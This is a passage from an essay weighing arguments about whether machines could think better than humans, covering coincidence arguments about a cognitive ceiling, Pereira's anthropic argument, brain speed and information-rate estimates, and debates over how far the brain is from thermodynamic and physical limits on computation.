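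Comparing task by task strengthens the coincidence argument less than it first appears to. Humans would need to be near the ceiling on every task separately. If ten abilities were unrelated and the chance for each were 5%, the probability would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But abilities are related, so these chances can't simply be multiplied. The calculation also isn't needed to show that humans aren't the best at everything, since squirrels and pocket calculators already outperform them at some tasks.

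Kelly's better objection is that AIs will beat us in many dimensions, but no single system will beat us at everything. He says engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut better than we can, but no single machine beats an average person at everything they do.

Kelly's point is a good reason to doubt that any mind could be the best possible at everything. It is a much weaker reason to doubt superhuman cognition in the broad sense, which requires only that a system be better than humans at most things, because human brains have to compromise too. A larger system can also avoid some compromises by holding several specialists. A phone contains a calculator and a chess program, and neither makes the other worse. It is an open question whether engineers can combine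 abilities such as judgement and imagination as easily, but the answer has little to do with whether intelligence has one dimension.

The choice of scale still matters within a single task. Suppose a person gets 99 answers out of 100 right. Measured by accuracy, that person is very close to the ceiling, since no system can get more than about 1% more answers right. But a system might make only a hundredth as many mistakes. That difference hardly matters for a single question, but it matters a lot for a plan with a hundred steps that must all go right. If mistakes in different steps are independent, somebody who gets each step right 99% of the time completes the plan 37% of the time, while a system that gets each step right 99.99% of the time completes it 99% of the time. People can therefore be close to the ceiling on every step of a job and still be far from it on the whole job.

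### When there is a reason for the coincidence

If natural selection pushed human cognition upwards until some limit stopped it, it would be no coincidence to find humans close to that limit; we should expect it. Similarly, the water in a full cistern often stands exactly at the overflow pipe, because it rises until it reaches the pipe and then runs out.

This objection weakens the coincidence argument more than any dispute about scales does. Suppose there is a 40% chance that some cause has placed humans within a factor of two of the ceiling, and that otherwise the logarithmic model applies, which gives a 5% chance that the ceiling is that close. The total chance is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.43, or 43%. Replacing the 5% with one in a million would only reduce the total to about 40%. The result depends almost entirely on how likely such a cause is, which the coincidence argument doesn't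 help us estimate.

The 40% is only an illustration. To defend a figure like that, a sceptic must show that something has brought humans close to a limit, and that the same limit applies to machines. Limits that apply to both are easy to find. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, is highly confident that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute a function that is beyond every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. People can't break the laws of physics either, but that doesn't mean they are at the limit of what physics allows.

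### Eyes, simple games and large brains

The eye is good evidence that evolution can reach a physical limit. Some cells in the human retina can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible quantity of light, so no camera could respond to less. Evolution pushed eyes towards this limit because animals that saw better in the dark found more food and avoided more predators. For sceptics of superhuman cognition, the eye is a very good model of how human cognition might also have reached a limit.

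But the eye is near the physical limit on only one measure, the sensitivity of its light-detecting cells. Evolution could not grow an eye as large as an eight-metre telescope mirror, which collects over a million times as much light as a wide-open pupil. The eye also cannot detect X-rays or radio waves, which other instruments can. In the same way, some basic operation in the brain, perhaps its use of energy, could be close to a physical limit even if the brain as a whole were far from the best possible thinker.

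Humans are at the ceiling in noughts and crosses, because the game is so small that anyone can learn to play it perfectly. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy likewise points out that no one can improve on a complete solution to checkers. On other tasks, extra intelligence is of little use. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) suggests that making a person more intelligent is unlikely to improve their driving, and that intelligence does not help anyone find meaning in random noise.

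Such tasks may be common in everyday life, partly because people design so much of it for themselves. They write forms that other people can fill in and build roads that ordinary drivers can follow. Humans are therefore close to the ceiling on many daily tasks, but on far fewer unsolved problems, since nobody designed cancer or number theory to suit the human mind. The pattern doesn't extend to harder games either. Programs have surpassed us at chess and Go, so no cause holds all thinking near the human level. A sceptic needs a cause that doesn't apply to those games but still applies to most other work.

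A third candidate is brain size. Some people claim that whales, elephants and humans separately evolved brains with roughly 100 to 200 billion neurons, and that growth then levelled off. They suspect a general limit on networks of this kind, perhaps because signals take too long to cross a larger brain. But three lineages are a small sample, the neuron counts are uncertain, and brains might well grow again in a few million years.

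Even if humans do stand at an upper limit, that limit probably applies to animals. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) attributes the limits that shape human thought largely to the fact that we are biological organisms, and notes that all vertebrates share them. Whales, elephants and humans have brains made of the same kinds of cells, so it wouldn't be surprising if they faced the same limits, but a machine made of other materials might not.

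The claim also implies that the number of neurons doesn't determine how well an animal thinks. Whales and elephants supposedly have at least as many neurons as we do, but they have produced no mathematics. If this is because they lack hands or language, as a defender might argue, then hands or language account for much of the difference, and a cap on the number of neurons doesn't limit what an animal can achieve.

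### What evolution selected for

Natural selection did not directly favor skill in science or mathematics. Our ancestors survived by finding food, judging one another's intentions and raising children, and a talent for proving theorems is unlikely to have given any of them more descendants. Evolution could therefore have brought us close to the upper limit in reading a friend's mood while leaving us far below it in algebra. Arithmetic is consistent with this, since even the cheapest calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive.

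A sceptic can answer that we do mathematics with general abilities, such as learning and noticing patterns, which selection did favour. If evolution pushed those abilities close to their limits, mathematics would benefit too, but only as far as abilities that evolved for other purposes allow. The calculator shows how much better a device designed for the task can be, at least in arithmetic, a narrow part of mathematics.

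It is also unclear that evolution has had time to reach an upper limit on intelligence. Most of the growth of the human brain happened within the last few million years, which is a short time for evolution. Brains have been about their present size for well over a hundred thousand years, and a sceptic may take this as a sign that they reached the limit. But growth would also have stopped if a bigger brain needed so much more food and made birth so much more dangerous that it no longer led to more surviving children. In that case, growth stopped because of biological constraints that engineers don't face.

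The likelihood of a common cause therefore depends on the task. A common cause is certain for noughts and crosses, and reasonably likely for some of the social skills our ancestors needed to survive. For mathematics and science, none of the candidates makes it likely. If someone puts the chance of a common cause at 2% for mathematics and otherwise accepts the logarithmic model, they get a 7% chance that the ceiling is within a factor of two of the best human mathematician. That is close to the original 5%, but it now depends on a judgement about evolution as well as a choice of scale.

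### Pereira's argument that we are typical

People can also argue from coincidence that superintelligence will not arrive. Pereira (2017) argues in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that if most minds that ever exist were superintelligent, it would be odd for us to find ourselves human. His argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were randomly selected.

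He borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie to show that this can apply to people who don't exist yet. In one century, three people each receive an emerald. Several centuries later, five thousand others each receive one. You have an emerald but don't know which century you live in. If everybody with an emerald bets on the earlier century, five thousand people lose and three win, so you should bet on the later one.

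Pereira's argument concerns AI++, Chalmers's term for a system vastly more intelligent than any human:

1. If we create one AI++, then we or other AI++s will create many.
2. If there are many, their minds will make up most of the conscious experience that ever exists.
3. AI++s probably don't make up most of it, because we should expect to be typical, and we are not AI++s.
4. So we will probably not create AI++.

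Suppose we initially consider two universes equally likely. In one, nobody creates AI++, and human-like minds have half of all conscious experience. In the other, AI++s dominate, and human-like minds have a thousandth. A random sample of experience is 500 times as likely to be human-like in the universe without AI++. Finding ourselves human therefore raises the probability of that universe from 50% to 99.8%.

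Pereira's weakest assumption is that minds should be weighted by their cognitive size. He needs this assumption to make humans typical. Other animals vastly outnumber us, and many are probably conscious, so if every mind counted equally, a random observer on Earth would almost certainly not be human. Pereira gives humans more weight because he thinks a human has far more conscious experience than a mouse. He compares this with the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans.

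The comparison helps only if we know how to measure the area. Pereira suggests that a measure from the integrated information theory of consciousness might work, but he concedes that we don't know whether human minds are large enough to make up for their small number. If they aren't, we are already highly untypical and can't use our typicality to rule out AI++. He also has little independent reason to pick this weighting over the many others that would leave us untypical. The argument about the ceiling has much the same problem, since a different choice of scale changed the probability from one in a million to 50%.

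His conclusion also doesn't follow under the self-indication assumption, which favours universes that contain more observers in our position. If both universes contain equally many humans, finding ourselves human supports neither, and the probabilities stay at 50%. Premise 2 may also be false, because AI++s might not be conscious. Pereira considers John Searle's argument that no digital computer could understand anything, and replies that individual neurons don't understand anything either, although brains do.

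Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that intelligence has an upper limit. Pereira says that it identifies no particular obstacle, and that civilisations like ours might tend to destroy themselves before they build superhuman minds. Because his argument is about which minds will exist and the coincidence argument is about which are possible, both conclusions could be true if minds far better than ours are possible but almost nobody ever builds one.

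## Does freedom from the brain's speed and size limits make better thinking possible?

Even if biology holds every animal to roughly our level, machines may escape that limit. Many people argue separately that some constraint, C, limits brains but not machines, so machines can think better than brains. *Plenty of Room Above Us* offers two candidates for C, attributing the human level to the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. Unlike the coincidence argument, this argument includes a specific constraint, so we can check whether that constraint really holds us back.

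The argument isn't valid as it stands. People have only ten fingers and robots can have more, but nobody expects a robot with fifty fingers to be better at algebra. Two premises are missing:

1. C is a binding constraint on cognition, which means that removing it would improve thinking because nothing else holds thinking at the same level.
2. Machines face no constraint of their own that would hold them back just as much.

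The first premise can fail even if C is a real handicap, because another limit may still hold the brain back. A restaurant with one overworked waiter won't serve dinner any sooner if it buys a faster oven. Brains probably have several such limits at once, because natural selection wouldn't favour improving one part beyond what the others could use. For example, larger brains have thicker nerve fibres, which carry signals faster. According to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, this may keep the shortest time a signal takes to cross the brain between one and five milliseconds, whatever the brain's size. But thick fibres take up room in the skull, so brains trade speed against size, and a brain that escaped only one of these limits might gain little.

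### How slow and how small is a brain?

AI Impacts gives the standard comparison of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer's clock ticks about two billion times. Nerve signals travel at hundreds of metres per second, and optical signals at 300 million. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, without the limit that a skull puts on the size of a brain.

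The firing rate is about right as a maximum. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* cites neurons in the auditory cortex that reach at least 150 spikes a second, though *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives average rates of only 1.5 to 4. The signal speed is too high for the brain. Researchers have measured speeds of up to 27 metres per second in the cortex of monkeys. The longest fibres in the human cortex are about 15 centimetres long, so a signal that crosses them in five milliseconds travels at 30 metres per second, about one ten-millionth of the speed of light.

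Slow neurons limit how many steps the brain can take one after another. *Plenty of Room Above Us* puts the maximum at about a hundred for any quick computation. The brain compensates by using its roughly 86 billion neurons to take a vast number of steps at once. It can process a complex image in about a tenth of a second, so slow neurons have not been much of a handicap for seeing. They should matter more for work such as long division, in which each step needs the result of the one before, and machines first overtook us at this kind of work.

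People can also keep very little in mind at once. *Artificial Stupidity* catalogues human limits that a machine would need to copy to pass as our equal. It cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that working memory holds seven concepts, give or take two. It also lists the psychological refractory period, a delay that occurs when we have to respond to two things in quick succession.

### Ten bits per second

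The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits can pick out one action from about a thousand (2¹⁰).

Their main example is a typist who copies 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Slow fingers don't seem to explain this low rate. In one record performance, a competitor looked at a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. By comparison, the light-detecting cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

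The estimate depends heavily on what counts as information. Zheng and Meister's examples range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimated 3 to 4 bits per second for the processes that select what reaches the conscious mind. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", although he accepted the argument for conscious tasks. He and a colleague later published a reply titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

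Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the figure covers only choices that change the outcome of a task. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes fine coordination of many muscles, but it counts as a single choice among a few possible turns. Jiang regards it as an open empirical question whether the brain also makes plans at a faster rate without those plans ever showing in behaviour.

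The rate also doesn't measure how good the thinking is. At 120 words a minute, a typist could copy Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, about 150,000 words, in 21 hours. Darwin took about twenty years to go from the idea to the book, so by this measure the typist would be thousands of times faster. *Information Theory and Cognition* notes that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was uneasy about applying it so freely. The theory deals with the whole set of messages somebody might have sent, but in thinking it matters which one they chose.

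However, even a rough estimate bears on the first missing premise. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as a person's entire behaviour, so slow neurons are a poor explanation for the slowness of human behaviour. A shortage of neurons is also a poor explanation, because a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of how monkeys make simple decisions about what they see, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex.

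The skull doesn't seem too small for our memories either. Zheng and Meister put the storage capacity of the brain's connections at no more than 50 terabytes. Somebody who memorised information at about 10 bits per second, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Critics may be right that this misses much of what we learn, but it would have to miss more than 99.9% of it before the space ran out. (The brain may store memories so inefficiently that it needs most of the space anyway.)

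Zheng and Meister think the real puzzle is why we can pursue only one train of thought at a time. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though a player who could examine them all at once would have a powerful advantage. One proposed explanation is that the first brains only had to steer one body towards one smell, and we inherited the arrangement. But nobody knows what in the brain causes this limit, so a machine that thought as well as we do might have it too. Even then, engineers could run several such machines side by side.

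These findings weaken the argument from size more than the argument from speed. Adding neurons to a brain helps only if a shortage of neurons was limiting it. But if engineers reproduced everything the brain does and ran every part faster, the whole process would finish sooner, whichever part had been the bottleneck.

### The 10,000-fold calculation

The best-known estimate of how much faster a machine could think appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It uses three round numbers. A transistor can switch a billion times a second. A fast neuron fires a hundred times a second. Suppose that doing the work of one spike takes a thousand switches, each of which has to wait for the one before. Then

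10⁹ ÷ 10³ = 10⁶ spikes' worth of work per second, and 10⁶ ÷ 10² = 10⁴.

The machine would be 10,000 times as fast as the brain. It would do more than 27 years of thinking in a day.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the figure as a lower bound on what physics permits for "the abstract work of human-style thinking". They don't predict how many transistor operations a full simulation of a neuron would need, and they say that a simpler machine in which each neuron is just "on" or "off" probably couldn't do a brain's work. The thousand switches cover only the signal that a spike passes on, not the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire. Nobody knows how long that computation would take in transistor switches, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand more in a row.

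The figure of a thousand switches in a row per spike is an assumption. If each spike took a million, the machine would still be ten times as fast as a brain, and at ten million the two would be equally fast. The figure of a hundred spikes a second may also understate the brain's speed, because some neurons time their spikes to within a millisecond. If we credit the brain with a thousand steps a second, the machine's advantage falls from a factor of 10,000 to 1,000. Only the largest of these errors would undermine the conclusion that a machine could be much faster.

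A more serious gap is that the calculation gives every neuron its own transistors. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that each neuron needs hundreds of them, so 86 billion neurons would need tens of trillions, all correctly connected and working at the same time. A computer with a thousandth of that hardware would have to handle the neurons in turn, and its speed-up would be 10 instead of 10,000, even though its transistors switched just as fast.

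Existing systems show that a faster clock need not speed up thought by the same factor. Suppose a language model writes 100 words a second on a chip that ticks a billion times a second. It uses ten million ticks for each word, because each word takes billions of calculations and the chip spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. A fast typist writes two words a second, so the model is 50 times as fast, although its chip ticks ten million times as fast as a neuron fires.

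Machines also have constraints, but these seem much looser than the brain's, which is all that the second missing premise requires. One constraint is distance. Light travels only 15 centimetres in one tick of a clock that ticks two billion times a second, so the far ends of a warehouse can't exchange signals at every tick. A signal at the speed of light could still cross a 100-metre warehouse three million times a second, whereas a nerve signal crosses a brain about 200 times a second. Power and heat may be tighter limits than distance, since every operation uses energy.

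These advantages matter only if somebody first builds a machine that does the right kind of computation. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this when they expect computers to calculate much faster than people soon after people figure out how to make them calculate "at all". A pocket calculator runs at transistor speed but cannot think. The speed argument therefore shows how a machine that already matched human thinking could surpass it, but gives no reason to expect that a machine will match it.

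### When a fast thinker has to wait

Much of the work that people want done is not thinking. Cells take days to grow in a dish, and a trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks has to wait for patients to have them or not. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If a share *s* of the job can't go any faster and the rest goes *N* times as fast, then

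overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, ten of them spent waiting for experiments. A thinker 10,000 times as fast would do the other 90 days' work in 13 minutes, so the project would take ten days and 13 minutes. That is just under ten times as fast, and no increase in the speed of thought could make it a full ten times. A thinker only ten times as fast would already finish in 19 days.

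| Share of the project spent waiting | Overall speed-up from thinking 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 2 |

Defenders of the speed argument can accept the law and still make several replies. Proving theorems and writing software involve little waiting, so the speed-up there could be enormous. In other work, the share of time spent waiting isn't fixed. A thinker with the equivalent of 27 years to plan each day of laboratory work might manage to run the experiments side by side, or to do without half of them, which would double the overall speed-up to 20. It could also work on thousands of other projects while it waited, if it had the laboratories. But all but the first of these replies depend on what the machine could think of or what equipment it had, and a high clock speed doesn't guarantee good ideas or enough equipment.

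### Better thinking, or more of it?

A chimpanzee whose brain ran 10,000 times as fast would have the same thoughts sooner, but it would not learn algebra. If speed, memory and copying increase only the amount of thinking, then a machine that matches human thinking and has all three will do nothing that people couldn't do with enough time and staff.

The line between quantity and quality isn't sharp, though, because more thinking often gives a better answer. A chess player, for example, has about 30 legal moves to consider at each turn. Looking four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. A player 10,000 times as fast can examine 8.1 billion in the same time and will usually choose a better move.

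A 10,000-fold increase in speed extends the search by only two full moves, from four to six, because each extra move multiplies the work by 30. A player who could immediately see which three moves deserved attention at each step could search twelve moves ahead with no more than the original effort, since 3¹² (about 530,000) is less than 30⁴ (810,000). Good judgement about where to look can therefore help more than the extra speed. Speed can help a machine acquire such judgement, for instance by letting it play millions of practice games, but only if it has a way to learn from them.

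Copying a mind has a similar weakness, because identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of one such person always make the same mistakes, their vote will be right only 60% of the time, and adding more copies won't help. Copying therefore mostly increases the quantity of thinking. To get better answers, engineers would have to make the copies differ, perhaps by giving them different experiences to share afterwards.

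Memory is the best candidate of the three for a difference in kind. Some ideas depend on seeing how a large number of things fit together, and a mind that holds about seven at once has to work through them in pieces. A mind that held seven thousand might notice a pattern that someone working in pieces would never think to look for. But people have always extended their memories with paper and diagrams. If humans are universal thinkers, able to understand anything given enough time and notes, then a larger memory would only make thinking faster. A larger memory also wouldn't be enough by itself, because the mind would still need a way to find the patterns in what it holds.

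Whether any of this makes a machine "superhuman" depends on the definition. If the standard is performance on most tasks, speed and numbers alone could be enough, because most work has a deadline and a budget. If Anyone Builds It argues that a strong advantage on one or two dimensions might be decisive, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example of people who dominated others without any great difference in their brains. That example supports the practical importance of a modest advantage, but because the brains were so similar, it can't show that a better kind of mind is possible.

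Speed alone doesn't satisfy Chalmers's definition of AI+. To conclude from the brain's limits that AI+ is feasible, we must also assume that a fast thinker with a large memory would discover better ways to think. People have discovered some, such as algebra and controlled experiments, with slow neurons and room for seven items in working memory. This makes the assumption plausible for a machine that could do what those people did, but it doesn't show how many better methods remain to be found.

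## How far is the brain from the limits of physics?

Thinking uses energy, and physics sets a minimum amount for some of the steps. If the brain already operates close to that minimum, machines can't think using much less energy than we do. If it uses millions of times more than the minimum, there may be a lot of room for improvement. People who have calculated this have reached both answers, largely because they count different things.

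### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out how much energy it takes to erase a bit, that is, to reset it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1. Before the reset, the device could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. But the basic laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state, so the difference has to survive somewhere outside the device. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

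The minimum heat per erased bit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this gives

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

The number of erasures the brain needs is harder to estimate. One way is to count synaptic events, in which a neuron passes a signal to another across a junction called a synapse. Jacob Cannell's blog post *Brain Efficiency* (2022) puts the number of synapses at about 2 × 10¹⁴, each active roughly once every two seconds, or about 10¹⁴ events a second. The brain uses enough energy for 70 million erasures per event at the minimum energy per erasure. If each event erases one bit, the brain uses 70 million times the minimum, and if each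 erases five, 14 million times.

Research on flies gives a similar figure. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, a blowfly uses around 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, which is about 17 million times Landauer's limit.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit loses none, because flipping it again restores it, so a device could in principle flip bits without producing any heat. Lloyd notes that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations are enough for any computation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert explains that Landauer's formula also assumes two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature, and that other cases need other formulas.

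### Cannell's case that the gap is small

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell thinks such comparisons use the wrong minimum, because no useful conventional computer could run at Landauer's limit.

He begins with reliability. Molecules jostle one another, so a switch that holds its bit with too little energy will flip by accident. At 0.02 electronvolts, roughly Landauer's limit, the switch is wrong 49% of the time. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.) At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate falls to about 1%. Highly reliable switches need about one electronvolt, roughly fifty times Landauer's limit.

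The brain's wiring also uses energy. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of pieces, each about a nanometre long, and holds that passing a bit along each piece takes as much energy as one switching operation. Suppose the brain has a million kilometres (10¹⁸ nanometres) of wiring that carries ten bits a second, and each bit takes 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. The wiring then needs at least 10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt.

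The last step concerns the synapses, where Cannell thinks each event roughly multiplies a signal by the strength of the connection. The synapse does this by letting charged particles through a membrane, and the number that get through varies at random. If the average number is *N*, the typical variation is about √*N*, so the relative error is about 1/√*N*. Eight-bit precision means distinguishing 256 levels, so √*N* must be about 256 and *N* about 65,000. Cannell uses 100,000 particles per event, at 0.1 electronvolts each. At 10¹⁴ events a second, that comes to 0.16 watts, and ten times as many events would need 1.6 watts.

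On these assumptions, the brain therefore needs at least one or two watts, and Cannell puts its actual use at ten. He concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size.

He also thinks the brain's slowness is a sensible way to use a small energy supply. An equivalent machine running a thousand times as fast would draw 10 kilowatts, and one running a million times as fast would draw 10 megawatts.

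### Is it a limit of physics or of engineering?

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* challenges all three steps. A reliable switch must hold more energy than Landauer's limit, but a designer could recover most of it when erasing the bit, much as an electric car recovers energy when it brakes. The laws of physics also don't require multiplication to be done by counting noisy particles. A digital device could in principle multiply two eight-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, whereas Cannell's synapse needs thousands. Moving a bit need not use up energy either. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without further energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving.

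Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit, and agreed that he should add this qualification more consistently. He pointed out that almost nobody works on reversible computers and that they may never be practical at room temperature. He may be right, but his claim then depends on a judgement about which devices are practical. A future invention might overturn that judgement, though it could not overturn a law of thermodynamics.

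Cannell's figure for wires is doubtful even for conventional machines. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a contest, partly funded by Cannell, for the best technical contributions to the debate. One winner, Steven Byrnes, objected that when the voltage rises at one end of a short wire on a chip, it rises along the whole wire together, so no piece of the wire has to copy a bit from the piece before it.

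Another winner, who writes as spxtr, tested the claim on a coaxial cable that anyone can buy. With one watt of input, 100 metres of the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry at most about 160 billion bits a second. That works out to 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), less than 1/150 of Cannell's minimum of about 10 femtojoules.

The contest's organiser had once given a talk on Cannell's view. After the contest, he was much more sceptical of that view and thought the model of wires was probably invalid, though he calls himself a layman in the subject.

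A coaxial cable is far thicker than a nerve fibre, so nobody could wire up a brain-sized machine with it. Spxtr also accepts that wires in ordinary chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and attributes this to engineering constraints. Cannell may therefore be roughly right about the machines people can build now, but his critics are right that thermodynamics doesn't set this limit.

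### What the brain spends its energy on

Neuroscientists also disagree about the gap. Levy and Calvert (2021) drew up an energy budget for the cortex in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. The preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. Even by this budget, neural computation is about 100 million times less efficient than the physical ideal.

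Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, explain how such an inefficient cell could still contain an almost perfectly efficient part. A neuron has to build up electric charge on its membrane before it fires. They classify 99.998% of the energy used as communication inside the neuron, which brings signals from the synapses to the place where firing begins. The rest goes to adding up those signals, and they argue that the last step of this, just before the neuron fires, uses close to *kT* ln 2 per bit. The same neuron is therefore either millions of times above Landauer's limit or almost at it, depending on which part of its work counts as computation.

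At the other extreme, *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates that Landauer's limit for a model of the whole brain is 2.37 watts. The brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, so it would be 79% efficient. But 2.37 watts corresponds to 8 × 10²⁰ bit erasures a second, or about nine billion per neuron. Zheng and Meister estimate that a cortical neuron outputs only about ten bits a second. The erasure figure is high because it counts each new stretch of a neuron's changing voltage as erasing the previous one. This assumes that the brain needs nearly every detail of its electrical activity, which makes it look efficient. The paper calls the 2.37-watt figure a rough reference.

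These estimates don't show how many steps good thinking requires. If a person takes two minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, their brain uses 2,400 joules. A chip can use about 1.3 billionths of a joule to fetch two numbers from memory, and much less to do the arithmetic, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. Even if every synapse worked at the physical limit, the brain's way of multiplying would still be enormously wasteful. Cannell accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at such tasks, and makes his claim about the tasks it evolved for, such as vision. Nobody knows the minimum number of steps needed for science or planning.

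### Thought per joule

Suppose that Cannell is right and that no machine can do much more thinking per joule than a brain. The amount of thinking a system does each second is

thinking per joule × joules per second.

Cannell's argument limits only the first factor, and engineers can raise the second by connecting a machine to the electricity grid. The supercomputer Frontier draws 21 megawatts, according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. That is about as much power as a million brains use, and the largest AI data centres now draw hundreds of megawatts.

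Cannell doesn't dispute this. He estimated that if we knew how the brain works, about a thousand graphics chips could run about a thousand brain-sized minds, using one kilowatt per mind. By his figures, that is a hundred times the power a brain uses, but he thinks the difference hardly matters because human workers cost at least ten thousand times as much as the energy they run on.

Energy does limit how many such minds there could be. In a comment under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell assumed a machine that draws far more power, 20 kilowatts. The world's power supply, which he put at less than five terawatts, could run at most 250 million of them. This limits the size of a collective superintelligence built from such hardware, but the limit is very high.

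It is easier to use extra power to run more minds than to run one mind faster. Cannell argues that a million graphics chips could run a million brain-sized minds at about our speed, but could not run one mind a thousand times as fast. Most of the chips' work is moving connection strengths in and out of memory, and using each strength for many minds at once saves energy.

A machine built more like a brain, with memory and processing in the same place, could run faster, but it would produce a lot of heat. Cannell calculates that a brain-sized one a million times as fast as ours would be hotter than the surface of the sun. His formula assumes that it loses heat only by radiation, and commenters under *Brain Efficiency* replied that engineers could pump the heat away. One imagined water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres. Heated from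 freezing to boiling point, the water would carry off about 400 megawatts, forty times what the machine produces. Nobody has built such pipes into something the size of a brain, but that is an engineering problem rather than a physical limit.

Cannell was mainly arguing about the pace of progress. If brains are a million times less efficient than they could be, hardware might improve a millionfold soon after machines match us, whereas progress should be slower if brains are already close to the limit. He says he doesn't need to show that no future technology could do better. His argument is therefore relevant to how suddenly superhuman cognition might arrive, but has little bearing on whether it is possible.

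### The limits on any computer

Some limits apply to every computer. No signal can travel faster than light, and quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/(2*E*) to move between two perfectly distinguishable states, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most 2*E*/(πħ) operations a second.

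Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass. That energy is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (from *E* = *mc*²), which allows at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Hans Bremermann had reached a similar figure in the 1960s, about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram, though Lloyd notes that critics accused him of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle in deriving it.

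Physics also limits memory. Jacob Bekenstein showed that a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits. For a sphere with the mass and size of a brain, this is about 2 × 10⁴² bits. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses store about 10¹⁵ bits.

| Quantity | Physical limit | Brain | Limit divided by brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal speed, metres a second | 3 × 10⁸ | 30 | 10⁷ |
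| Erasures a second on 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁴ synaptic events | about 10⁸ |
| Operations a second for 1.4 kilograms | 8 × 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁴ synaptic events | about 10³⁷ |
| Bits of memory | 2 × 10⁴² | 10¹⁵ | about 10²⁷ |

A synaptic event may count as several operations, but even a thousand per event would leave a gap of 10³⁴. Other physicists have proposed tighter limits that take gravity into account. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* calculates that a one-kilogram computer working one step at a time can perform at most 10⁴² operations a second, which is still 10²⁸ times the brain's rate.

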